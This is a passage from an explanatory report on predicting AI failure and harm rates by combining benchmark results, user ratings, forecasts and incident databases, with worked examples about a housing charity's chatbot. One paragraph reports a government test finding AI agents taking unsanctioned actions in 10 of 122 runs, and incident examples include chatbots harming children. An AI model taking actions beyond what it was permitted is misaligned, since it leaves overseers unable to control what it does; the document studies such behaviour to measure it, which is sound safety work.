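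These estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and they took the rates of bad responses from deliberately challenging conversations, so those rates are probably too high for ordinary ones. Their simulation gave only a 58.6% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen. Even so, the estimates show that a builder could go badly wrong by treating the raw count as a rate.

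Mengesha and colleagues define a rate by asking who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and what period the rate covers. A builder who fixes all four in advance can't quietly switch from harms per user to harms per message because the second looks better.

#### Driving data

Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions and disengagements, events in which the car hands control back to the driver. Researchers have analysed these reports together with the miles driven.

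Suppose a company reports 12 disengagements in 60,000 miles, a rate of 0.2 per 1,000 miles. If the rate is constant, the probability of at least one disengagement on a journey is

1 − exp(−rate × miles)

which is about 1% for a journey of 50 miles. A regression can let the rate vary with fog, traffic or the software version, and the predictor then returns a probability for each journey.

Even here, two companies' rates may not be comparable. One may test on quiet suburban roads and the other in a city centre, and a cautious safety driver will take over sooner than a relaxed one. A disengagement may also have prevented an accident, so disengagements should not be counted as accidents.

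#### Tests with a known number of runs

Testers can calculate how often a behaviour occurs because they know how many times the system ran. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 14%. This rate applies only to the conditions of that test and may not hold in an office, where the tasks, tools and safeguards are different.

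A test without any failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

upper 95% bound = 3 / n

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. They also have to be independent, so running 10 prompts 30 times each doesn't amount to 300 trials.

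### Correcting a sample enriched with incidents

A builder can still train a predictor on incidents by adding ordinary uses in which nothing went wrong. If harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 uses, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one incident, which is too few to learn from. The builder might instead collect 500 incidents and 500 ordinary uses. The predictor will then greatly overestimate the probability of harm, because half of its training examples are incidents.

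The correction works on the odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

corrected odds = model odds × true odds of an incident / sample odds

If the predictor assigns a probability of 0.8 to a use, the model odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The true odds are 1 to 9,999, and the sample odds are 1 to 1. The corrected odds and probability are both about 0.0004, so an output of 0.8 means a risk of about 1 in 2,500, four times the average. Like recalibration, the correction leaves the AUC unchanged.

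Incident databases usually lack all three things the formula requires: comparable non-incidents, the true incident rate, and reporting that doesn't depend on the features.

If the incidents come from newspaper articles and the ordinary uses from chat logs, a predictor can tell them apart by writing style alone. To prevent such shortcuts, the builder has to describe both groups with the same fields and take the ordinary uses from the same systems and period as the incidents.

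The true rate has to come from another source, such as a company's logs or a large test. An error in that rate carries through to the result. If harm really occurs in 1 of 1,000 uses, the corrected probability in the example is 0.004 instead of 0.0004.

Selective reporting does the most damage, because no single correction can remove it. Suppose a chatbot is equally dangerous in English and Hindi, but 20% of the English incidents reach the database and only 2% of the Hindi ones. The predictor will learn that the odds of harm are ten times as high in English. A single correction lowers both odds by the same factor, so the false difference remains. A builder who knew the reporting rate for each language could give each Hindi incident ten times the weight of an English one, but those rates are rarely known.

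### Estimating rare behaviour from ordinary tests

A developer can predict some rare failures without incident reports. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) starts from an ordinary set of test prompts and measures how likely each is to produce a particular harmful output. This probability may be far too low for the output ever to appear in the test, but a developer can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives each word of the output.

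A few prompts are much riskier than the rest, and a larger sample will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that the riskiest prompt's probability of producing unwanted behaviour rises in a regular way with the number of prompts sampled. When this probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent moves towards zero by about the same factor each time the sample grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, and the riskiest of a million about 1 in 340.

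In the experiments, such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the test contained, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemistry. This is a much better basis for a probability than a collection of news stories. But the test prompts have to resemble those that users will send, and someone looking for a harmful answer won't choose prompts at random. The method also predicts only what the model will write, and whether that text harms anyone depends on what people do with it.

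### Finding what the tests missed

Incident reports are more useful for deciding which failures to test for than for estimating how often they happen. The largest recent example is *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,331 incidents in which someone under 18 suffered harm or plausibly could have. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC 141 and AIID 47. Two of the researchers coded the harm in each incident and the failure most directly involved.

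| Main failure | Incidents | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and oversight | 779 | 59% | Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics on 13-year-olds' accounts |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Pupils in Spain used an app to make fake nude images of classmates |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | A school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of children's personal data |

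Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing a model alone can't anticipate the harms most often documented for children, but the data support a slightly weaker conclusion. Despite the study's title, nobody checked how the systems in these incidents had scored on benchmarks, so it is unknown how many were "safe by benchmark". The shares also cover only incidents that reached the press, so they probably miss model failures such as a tutoring program teaching thousands of children a wrong formula.

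The coding is uncertain too. On a sample of 150 incidents, the two coders' agreement about the type of failure had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually want 0.80 for firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings about failures provisional. The coders also recorded only one main failure per incident, even when more than one thing went wrong. For example, the weapons detector's mistake became serious because no person checked the alarm before armed police arrived and handcuffed the student. Still, the gap between 15% and 85% is probably too wide for coding errors alone to explain.

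#### From an incident to a test

The individual cases are more useful than the percentages. The girls in the Spanish images had never used the app, so a test that considers only harm to users would have missed the harm to them. Li and colleagues also found that most of their 499 incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the system. A builder should therefore record harm to third parties as a separate outcome.

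In another case, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule. A test that scores one reply at a time can't detect this kind of harm, so each instance has to be a whole conversation, or several weeks of conversations.

The weapons detector case shows how to turn an incident into a test that measures a failure rate. The tester photographs chip bags, umbrellas, phones and other harmless objects at different distances and in different light, runs the detector on 3,000 independent images, and counts the false alarms. If there are none, by the rule of three the false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or an average of one false alarm a day in a school where the detector checks 1,000 students daily. The results also become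 training data for the predictor, covering the detector's successes as well as its failures.

#### Weighting severity and checking coverage

Incident reports can also show how bad a failure can get, which a benchmark score leaves out. The risk of a use is

expected harm = probability of failure × average severity

and a false alarm that can bring armed police to a school deserves more weight than a misspelled name. The average severity of reported cases is too high for this formula, however. If a detector raises 200 false alarms and staff quietly resolve 199, only the one that ends in handcuffs is likely to reach a database. The operator's own logs are a better source for the average, and the incident reports for the worst case.

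To check coverage, a builder can list all the types of harm in the databases and count the test instances for each. If 15 of 40 types have no instances, the predictor has no direct examples of those 15 to learn from. It is better to prioritise these gaps by how severe the harm could be than by how many database entries it has, because the number of entries depends heavily on press coverage. The list will still lack new types of harm until somebody reports them, so a count of zero doesn't mean that a system is safe.

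### What companies have to report

Mandatory reporting could remove some of the press's influence, but current laws produce little data that researchers can use. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk, to report them to the EU's AI Office. Neither kind of report has to be made public, and no EU body has to combine them. Data on high-risk systems will also take longer to arrive, because an amendment moved the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).

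California's law covers only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these developers must report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, but the law doesn't require the state to publish the reports. A similar law in New York takes effect in 2027. Most everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving someone the wrong dose, fall outside both laws.

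Researchers therefore still depend mainly on news-based databases. If authorities decide to share their reports, three extra fields would make them much more useful for prediction: the exact version of the system, the task it was doing, and the number of times people used it for that task in the same period.

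## Combining the sources in one predictor

The simplest way to combine the four sources is to put all their records in one table and train a predictor on every row. Suppose a housing charity wants to predict whether a chatbot will give tenants legally correct answers. The charity has 50,000 benchmark results on legal questions (90% correct), 4,000 ratings from tenants (80% thumbs up), 300 forecasts by its advisers (85% on average) and 12 incident reports. A lawyer has also graded 20 of the chatbot's answers to tenants and found 14 (70%) correct.

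The average outcome in the combined table is 89%. Benchmark results make up 92% of the rows, so they largely determine what the predictor learns. Only the lawyer's grades give direct evidence about the outcome the charity cares about, but deleting them would change the average by less than 0.01 percentage points.

The outcome column means different things in different rows. A 1 can stand for a correct exam answer or a satisfied tenant, 0.85 is an adviser's forecast, and a 0 from an incident report means harm that somebody noticed. Some of the benchmark results may come from an older version of the chatbot. One mistake can also appear in several rows. For example, a tenant who loses a deposit because of a wrong answer may press thumbs down and then talk to a newspaper, whose article is recorded in two incident databases.

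A column that names the source solves part of the problem. The predictor can then learn that approval is 10 points higher than the lawyer's grades, and the charity can ask for predictions with the source set to "lawyer". But 20 grades are far too few for it to learn that the gap is wide for questions about eviction and narrow for questions about repairs.

### Two experiments with stacked labels

In *Meta-Router*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested stacking on routers that choose between an expensive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a cheaper one, Gemma 3 12B. Both models answered the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench, a benchmark with scoring rules written by doctors. GPT-5-mini produced graded labels by scoring the answers against those rules, and preference labels by picking the better answer without seeing the rules. Each router got 100, 500 or 1,000 graded labels, plus preference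 labels for the other training conversations. With 100 graded labels, it had 44 preference labels for each graded one.

The router that trained on both kinds of label in one pool gained little, even when it had more grades. Other routers first estimated how far preference and graded quality differ for each kind of request, added that difference to the preference labels, and then trained on all the labels. They did better, especially when grades were scarce. But the same model produced both kinds of label, so the experiment can't show how far real patients' preferences would differ from graded quality.

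Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, had more success with stacking. They added labels of another kind to 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, after converting all the data to records of whether a strong or a weak model gave the better answer. Their main measure is the share of the quality gap between the two models that a router recovers, averaged over different budgets. Random routing scores about 0.50. The ranges in the table cover four types of router.

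| Test | Added labels | Votes only | Votes and added labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | About 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers | 0.47–0.52 | 0.57–0.60 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | About 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4 | 0.44–0.48 | 0.53–0.62 |
| MT Bench (open-ended questions) | The same GPT-4 judgements | 0.39–0.61 | 0.68–0.80 |

The votes alone were almost useless for exam questions, but adding about 2% more data changed that. The GPT-4 judgements, which cost around $700, helped most on MT Bench. A language model also marks that test, so some of the gain may come from preferences the judges share. The smaller gain on GSM8K is better evidence because its problems have definite answers.

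The two studies may have had different results with stacking because their sources overlap to different degrees. Few Arena prompts look like exam questions, so RouteLLM's routers could learn one pattern for exams and another for chat. In the health experiment, both kinds of label covered the same kind of conversation but trained the router toward different choices. If this explanation is right (neither study tests it), stacking is most harmful when sources cover the same tasks but measure different things.

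### Preparing the records

Preparation has five steps. They go in this order because each relies on the one before.

#### Fix the target outcome

The charity has to write down the outcome it wants to predict, for example "a housing lawyer would call this answer correct for a tenant in England", because every later choice depends on it. A thumbs up is then evidence about that outcome rather than the outcome itself.

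The measure used in training can still differ from the one the builder cares about. In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) compared two ways of predicting how well a classifier will score on a new case. They trained one assessor directly on the target score and another on a different score, then converted the second assessor's predictions to the target score. Training on the log score, the counterpart of log-loss, beat direct training on 8 of 10 data sets when the target was the quadratic score, a rescaled Brier score, and on 9 of 10 when the target was the spherical score, another proper scoring rule.

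Signed error (positive for overestimates, negative for underestimates) was one of the substitutes that did badly. When the task was to predict a number, assessors trained on signed error were poor at predicting the error's size. Overestimates and underestimates cancel, so such an assessor tends to predict an error near zero. Training on thumbs up minus thumbs down causes a similar problem, since a request with 50 of each gets the same score of zero as one that nobody rated.

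These results all come from tabular data and tree-based subject systems, so they support little more than trying log-loss first. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also compared only how well the assessors ranked cases, and predictions converted from one score to another can rank cases well but still be wrong on average. For example, suppose a classifier gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 on half of a group of cases and 0.1 on the rest. Its average Brier score is 0.41, but its average log score corresponds to a probability of 0.3, which converts to a Brier score of 0.49.

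#### Match system versions and dates

Each record needs to include the exact version of the subject system, because versions of a model can differ as much as those of GPT-3.5 did on safety questions. If the version is missing, the builder can fill it in when the date of use and the provider's release history identify it. Otherwise, the builder can still use the record for a general estimate of that model family, but not for one of a specific version.

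For an incident, the relevant date is the day of the event, which may be months before the article was published. Dates also determine which information the predictor may use. If the charity trains on a request from March, the approval rate it uses as an input must come from ratings made before that request. Otherwise the predictor trains on information that wasn't available at the time, and it looks more accurate in testing than it will be in use.

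#### Put tasks on common features

The same annotator should score an exam question, a tenant's message and a newspaper report on the same scales, such as demand levels, without knowing which source each came from.

The builder can then check how much the sources overlap. Ong and colleagues computed a similarity score between each test and the training data. The score for MMLU rose from 0.48 to 0.57 when they added the 1,500 exam questions, and routers generally did better on tests that resembled their training data. If the charity's benchmark has no questions about eviction, weighting cannot supply evidence about eviction.

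#### Remove duplicates

Duplicate results make a predictor overconfident. If each of 100 results appears three times and the copies are counted as 300 separate results, the confidence interval will be about 1.7 times too narrow. If copies of the same result are in both the training and test data, the predictor can also score well on the test by memorizing the result.

Comparing identifiers won't reveal every duplicate result in public repositories. In the Every Eval Ever repository, Batzner and colleagues give each contributed run a random identifier, because no fixed set of settings reliably identifies a run. They deliberately keep repeated and conflicting runs and leave deduplication to users. One HELM result could therefore appear as a log file, a leaderboard entry and a number copied from a paper, each with a different identifier. To find such duplicates, whoever builds the predictor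 has to compare the question text, system version, response and test date.

Reruns of a question are not duplicates. At temperature 0, a rerun can be hard to tell from a copy because the responses may be identical, but an identical rerun adds little information.

Duplicates across sources should be merged into one record that keeps each source's observation. The lost deposit, for example, is one event that appears as a thumbs down, a complaint and an incident report.

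#### Give each source a role

A source can supply labels, input features, test cases or a prior, which is a starting estimate that later data adjust. The best role for a source depends on the outcome being predicted.

| Source | If the target is a correct answer | If the target is harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grades on the builder's own tasks | Labels, with a random part kept as the test set | Labels, if the expert also records harm |
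| Benchmark results | Prior, or labels at reduced weight | Input feature |
| User approval | Input feature, or labels with a known error | Input feature |
| Forecasts | Input feature, or prior for a new system | Input feature, or prior |
| Incident reports | Ideas for test cases | Ideas for test cases, and labels if exposure and reporting are known |

A source can have several roles, but a single record can't be both a training label and a test case.

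### Four designs

| Design | Preferable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One source as features for another's labels | The builder has at least a hundred or so labels of the right kind | Too many features for the number of labels |
| Separate predictors with combined outputs | Different organisations hold the data, or the sources change at different times | Averaging probabilities of different outcomes |
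| Borrowing at reduced weight | A large source measures the right outcome on somewhat different tasks | A weight chosen by guesswork |
| Joint model | Several error-prone sources cover the same tasks, and some records show the true outcome | Wrong assumptions about the errors |

#### One source as features for another's labels

In this design the lawyer's grades are the only labels. For each graded answer, the charity looks up what the other sources would have predicted beforehand and fits

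logit P(correct) = a + b₁ · logit(benchmark estimate) + b₂ · (approval rate on similar requests) + b₃ · logit(forecast)

Fitting the predictor determines how much weight each source gets. If advisers are always too optimistic, the fitted value of a falls. If their forecasts carry no information, the fitted value of b₃ is near zero. The label column contains only one kind of outcome.

By a common rule of thumb, the design needs ten labelled cases of the rarer outcome per feature. With three features and a 30% failure rate, that means about 100 graded answers, but the charity has 20.

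Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) worked far below that limit in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*. They used scores on 160 benchmark tasks to predict 55 scores from human evaluations, in which more than 2,000 paid annotators had compared four Llama 2 chat models with GPT-3.5 on over 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations. For each human score, the researchers fitted a linear regression to three of the models and predicted the score of the fourth. Most predictions were close to the actual scores.

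But four models is a small sample. If the scores were unrelated, about 367 of the 8,800 pairs of a benchmark and a human score would still rank the four models in the same order by chance. The models also differ mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, so any two scores that improve with size will correlate. Schaeffer and colleagues describe three underlying dimensions in the correlations, but data on four models can't contain more than three. They themselves warn against over-interpreting the predictions.

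Human scores for safety, and for two categories of adversarial prompt, were exceptions that went down as most benchmark scores went up. This may be because more capable models are easier to talk into harmful answers, or because the safety tests were poor. Either way, a builder who uses benchmark results as a feature should estimate the sign of the relationship from the data rather than assume that higher scores predict better outcomes.

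#### Separate predictors with combined outputs

In this method, the builder trains a separate predictor on each source and combines only their probabilities. For one tenant's question, a benchmark-based predictor might give 90%, a predictor based on corrected approval 73%, and an adviser 60%. The average of their log-odds corresponds to 77%. If past grades show the benchmark predictor is the least reliable, the charity could give it a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.4 each, which lowers the combined probability to 73%.

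This is a simpler version of the feature design. It uses a few weights instead of a larger model, so it works with fewer labels. The charity can also retrain the approval predictor every week without changing the others, and a law firm could contribute probabilities without handing over its clients' messages. Zhou and colleagues list this kind of federation, with several users and stakeholders, among the field's open problems.

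The weights have to come from predictions on cases the predictors didn't train on, because a flexible predictor can fit its own training cases almost perfectly and would then get far too much weight. One remedy is to split the data into five parts and predict each part with a version of each predictor trained on the other four.

All the probabilities must also refer to the same outcome. Averaging a 90% chance of a correct answer with a 99% chance of no harm doesn't give the probability of any outcome.

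#### Borrowing at reduced weight

The charity has 20 graded answers of its own, and the same chatbot got 180 of 200 questions right on a public exam in housing law. Exam questions are tidier than tenants' messages, so the exam deserves some weight but not full weight. If each exam question counts as a fraction w of a local case, the estimated success rate is

(1 + 180w + 14) / (2 + 200w + 20)

The added 1 and 2 come from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely before any results are seen. This prior has the same effect as one extra success and one extra failure.

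Full pooling (w = 1) gives 88%. Giving the exam one fifth weight, as if it were 36 right out of 40, gives 82%. The local data alone give 70%, or 68% with the prior used in the other two estimates. The exam and the local cases seem to differ, because a chatbot that was right 90% of the time with tenants would have only about a 1% chance of getting 14 or fewer answers right out of 20.

The builder can use held-out data to choose the weight. They leave out one local case, estimate the success rate from all the other data, score that estimate on the omitted case, and repeat this for all 20 cases. The last column shows the average log-loss. Answering 50% every time would give 0.693.

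| Weight of the exam | Equivalent number of local cases | Estimated success rate | Log-loss on the left-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68% | 0.660 |
| 1/20 | 10 | 75% | 0.655 |
| 1/10 | 20 | 79% | 0.664 |
| 1/5 | 40 | 82% | 0.682 |
| 1 | 200 | 88% | 0.733 |

Full pooling does worse than a coin toss. A weight of 1/20 does best, but 20 cases are too few to show that it is better than a weight of 0, because the difference is less than 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.035. It would be more reliable to pick the weight that works best across several earlier chatbots for which the charity has both exam results and graded answers. The cases used to choose the weight can't also serve as the final test.

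A fixed weight matters less as local data accumulate. With 140 of 200 local answers correct, weighting the exam at one fifth would move the estimate only from 70% to 73%. The same weighting works for a predictor of single requests, which would be trained to minimise the loss on local cases plus w times the loss on exam questions.

The weight can also vary from one question to the next. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) used real requests to decide which benchmark questions to count. They trained a model to find questions people wrote on the web, and matched each one with the most similar question in a pool of existing benchmarks. This produced a test of 4,000 questions with known answers and a harder version with 1,000.

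MixEval and its hard version ranked models much as Chatbot Arena's voters did, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.96. The correlation was 0.78 for GSM8K and 0.28 for MBPP, a set of programming problems. Drawing the same number of questions from each benchmark at random, instead of matching them one by one, worked less well. A run cost about 6% as much as a run of MMLU. Ni and colleagues estimated that collecting enough votes to rank one model costs about $2,900.

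The method uses web queries to set the mix of tasks, benchmarks to supply the labels, and Arena votes to check the result. But a high rank correlation is easier to get when the models range from GPT-4o down to small models that get half the questions wrong. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored almost the same on the hard version (42.8 and 43.0), yet Haiku's Arena rating was 76 points higher, which means people should prefer its answer about 61% of the time. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the method predicts rankings, not whether a model will answer a particular request correctly.

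#### A joint model

A joint model treats all the sources as imperfect measurements of one hidden quantity, the probability p that the system answers a request correctly. It starts with a formula for p, such as the Rasch model:

logit(p) = ability − difficulty

Each kind of record then gets its own equation.

Benchmark results: P(marked correct) = (1 − m) · p + k · (1 − p)

Approval: P(thumbs up) = t · p + f · (1 − p)

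Forecasts: logit(forecast) = c + d · logit(p) + random error

Reported harm: expected number of reports = n · (1 − p) · h · r

In the benchmark equation, m is the share of correct answers marked wrong and k is the share of wrong answers marked correct. In the approval equation, t and f are the shares of correct and wrong answers that users approve. For forecasts, c and d describe the forecaster's bias, as in recalibration but in the opposite direction. In the last equation, n is the number of uses, h is the chance that a wrong answer causes harm, and r is the chance that the harm is recorded in a database. Software looks for the values that make all the records together most probable.

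As an example of combining the evidence, suppose the chatbot's success rate on questions about deposits is 50%, 70% or 90%, with all three equally likely at first. It gets 7 of 10 benchmark questions right, with no marking errors. Tenants approve 16 of 20 other answers, and earlier grading gave t = 0.95 and f = 0.40. An unbiased adviser (c = 0, d = 1, and random error with a standard deviation of 1) forecasts 80%.

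| Evidence so far | 50% success | 70% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Benchmark | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Benchmark and approval | 16% | 77% | 8% |
| Benchmark, approval and forecast | 8% | 85% | 7% |

If the charity had counted every thumbs up as a correct answer, the approval data would have lowered the probability of the 50% rate to about 1%. The joint model lowers it less because it accounts for wrong answers that tenants liked.

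The model also assumes that the sources make their errors independently once p is known. If the adviser formed her forecast by reading the same benchmark results, the last row counts them twice. If confident prose misleads both tenants and an automatic judge, the model counts one mistake as two confirmations. t and f may also differ between kinds of request, as the gap between preference and graded quality did in Zhang and colleagues' method. A builder needs both kinds of label on similar requests to estimate such differences. Zhang and colleagues propose discarding preference records that resemble nothing in the graded data.

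A subtler danger is that fitting the model can change what the hidden quantity p means. With 4,000 ratings, a few forecasts and no expert grades, p may become the probability that tenants like an answer. To prevent this, at least one source has to measure the real outcome with little or no error, as the lawyer's grades do here. Even 20 grades give some protection, but a few hundred would be much better.

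### Harm rates and reporting rates

In the equation for reported harm, h and r appear only as a product, so incident counts can't separate them. Suppose the charity's chatbot has given a million answers, and 30 cases of harm have reached the databases. That could mean that 1 answer in 1,000 causes harm and 3% of cases are recorded, or that 1 in 10,000 causes harm and 30% are recorded. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since 3,000 reports from 100 million answers would fit both explanations equally well. Bayesian software will still produce an estimate of each rate, but the split between them comes entirely from the priors.

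Other data can help separate the reporting rate from the harm rate. If the charity learns of 200 confirmed cases of harm from legal-aid files and finds 6 of them in the databases, the reporting rate is about 3%, and the harm rate is about 1 in 1,000. With only 6 matches, the 95% interval for the reporting rate runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%, so the harm rate could be from 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 370. The 200 cases must also be typical of all cases of harm. Cases taken from newspapers instead would make reporting look far more complete than it is.

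Incident counts alone can be enough to compare harm rates if the reporting rate stays the same. If one version of the chatbot produces 30 reports per million answers and the next produces 15, the unknown reporting rate cancels out of the ratio, and the harm rate has halved. A constant reporting rate is a strong assumption, because journalists lose interest in a type of failure once it stops being new.

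### The case for keeping the sources separate

The combinations described here use only benchmark-style grades and preferences, not forecasts or incident reports. The two router studies train on both grades and preferences. Schaeffer and colleagues predict human preferences from benchmarks, and Ni and colleagues use preferences to check a benchmark. The joint model with all four sources is therefore built from familiar parts, but no experiment has tested it.

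Another reason to report each source separately is that a single number hides disagreement between them. The charity's director learns more from "90% on the exam, 80% approval, 70% according to the lawyer" than from "75%", since the three figures suggest that the chatbot does better in exams than with real tenants, and that tenants don't notice all its mistakes. Separate figures also limit the effect of an error in one source. If a software fault marks every blank answer as correct, it affects only the exam figure. A source that is kept out of training can still serve as an independent check.

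Somebody still has to decide whether the chatbot may answer the next tenant, and they need a probability to do so. A director who looks at three figures and settles on "about 75%" has also combined them, but with weights nobody can inspect or test. An explicit formula can be wrong too, but the charity can score it on held-out cases and correct it.

The reply is convincing when the sources bear on the same outcome and the combination predicts held-out cases better than the best single source. It doesn't justify merging different outcomes, so the probability of a correct answer and the probability of harm should stay separate. The charity can still show the three separate figures beside the combined 75%. If approval rises after an update while the exam score stays flat, the charity can ask the lawyer to grade another batch of answers.

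## Testing whether the predictor can be relied on

A predictor can look accurate in a test and still fail in use if the test cases are too similar to the training cases. The usual method is to split the records at random, for example 80% for training and 20% for testing. This measures the predictor's accuracy on more records of the same kind, but not on a new benchmark, a new system or next year's users.

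### Splitting the data

The builder should withhold from training whatever will be new when the predictor is in use.

| Intended use | What to hold out | What a random split leaks |
|---|---|---|
| More requests of familiar kinds to the same system | Whole groups of similar questions | Other versions of the same question |
| A new kind of task | Whole benchmarks and their near-duplicates | The system's usual success rate on that benchmark |
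| A new system | Whole model families | Results of sister models |
| The coming months | Everything after a cut-off date | Later systems and later habits of users |

Variants of the same question can easily leak between development and test sets. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) presents a benchmark for AI tutors with 360 families of questions, each containing an average of nine variants that share the same core. The researchers assigned whole families to either development (30%) or testing (70%). If they had split the questions individually at random, about 94% of the test questions would have had at least one sibling in the development set (1 − 0.7⁸).

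Near-copies of training samples can make up most of a test set. *Refnd* (2026) describes a random split of data on peptides (short chains of amino acids) in which 1,494 test samples closely resembled training samples and 231 did not.

Holding out one benchmark may not be enough to test a predictor, because benchmarks overlap. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, found that two underlying dimensions explain 90% of the variation in 5,452 models' scores on the 57 subjects of MMLU. If a predictor is given a model's score in high-school chemistry, predicting its score in college chemistry is an easy test.

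Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For two related Llama models, the figure was 97%. If one such model is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the training data probably already contains much of what the predictor is supposed to predict.

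A builder can't identify every such pair by company name. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of these cases, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A builder can find other related models by comparing their answers, then keep near-identical models on the same side of the split. But related models don't always have to be held out. A firm that only upgrades from one version of a model to the next will have the old version's results when it needs a prediction, so the predictor should have them in the test too.

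Splitting the data by release date most closely matches the task of predicting how a new model will behave. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicted the benchmark scores of 27 models using data from earlier models and a few of each new model's own scores. The typical error was 9.2 points with one of the new model's scores, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Adding a few scores from the new model improved predictions more than adding results from more old models.

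How the data is split into training and test sets can also change which predictor performs best. *Provenance-grouped protocol for evaluating machine learning in perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) compares models that predict the efficiency of solar cells. Methods based on decision trees did best when the training and test data shared recipes or publications. Neural networks did better on cells from later years, because trees can't predict an efficiency above the range they were trained on. A random forest that predicts AI results has a similar weakness. If a system is more capable than any in the training data, the forest will predict roughly the same results for it as for the strongest system in that data.

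A builder who wants to predict a new system's results on a new kind of task has to hold out both systems and tasks. Suppose every model has answered the same questions, and the builder holds out 10% of the questions as new benchmarks and 10% of the models as new families. Only 1% of the records are then new in both respects and can go into the test set, while 81% can go into training. The remaining 18% are new in one respect and have to stay out of both sets, apart from the new system's reference instances.

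The predictor's settings also need to be chosen on data separate from the test set. If a builder tries 20 settings on the test set and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck. *No Answer Needed* (2025) used one set of trivia questions to choose which layer of a language model to read for signs of failure, and kept the other data sets for testing.

### Baselines

A Brier score of 0.14 may be good or useless, depending on how simpler methods score on the same cases. The simplest method is to predict the system's average success rate every time. If a chatbot answers 80% of tenants' questions correctly, this method gets a Brier score of 0.16, so 0.14 looks like an improvement.

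The next baseline is the average for each type of task. Suppose half the questions are about repairs, where the chatbot is right 95% of the time, and half are about eviction, where it is right 65% of the time. Predicting those two rates scores 0.1375, which is slightly better than the predictor's 0.14. The averages have to come from the training data, since nobody knows the test set's success rates in advance.

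A third baseline is the system's own confidence, measured at the same point as the prediction. Another model's judgement can be harder to beat. In one comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at judging whether Llama3-70B's answers were right.

For a new system, an even simpler baseline is to copy the results of the earlier system that most resembles it. *Anchor Points* (2023) found this surprisingly accurate for single questions, and comparing answers to ten random questions was almost enough to find the best match.

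Finally, a predictor that combines several sources has to predict better than one that uses only the best source. Otherwise, the extra sources add possible errors without improving the predictions.

### Removing one source at a time

To find out what a source contributes, the builder retrains the predictor without it and compares both versions on the same test cases. Blanking out the source in the finished predictor is a different test, because the remaining weights were fitted with the source present.

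Suppose the housing charity now has 1,000 lawyer-graded answers that were not used in training, 800 about repairs and 200 about eviction. The table shows invented Brier scores.

| Version | All | Repairs | Eviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 0.144 | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| Without benchmark results | 0.146 | 0.122 | 0.244 |
| Without forecasts | 0.145 | 0.121 | 0.243 |
| Without benchmark results and forecasts | 0.174 | 0.150 | 0.270 |
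| Without tenants' approval | 0.154 | 0.140 | 0.210 |

Removing either the benchmark results or the forecasts alone seems to make little difference to the predictor, but removing both harms it more than any other change. The advisers may have based their forecasts on the benchmark, so that either source can replace the other. The charity could drop one of them as long as it keeps the other.

Approval helps on average but hurts on eviction questions, which is plausible because users often miss legal mistakes. Before acting on this difference, the charity should check that it isn't due to chance. It should compare the two versions on the same requests, so that chance variation in which requests were sampled affects both alike. Smola pairs all comparisons for this reason. If the paired differences on the eviction questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error for 200 questions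 is about 0.011, and a gap of 0.030 is probably real. If the charity tested 20 topics instead of two, however, about one would show a "significant" difference by chance.

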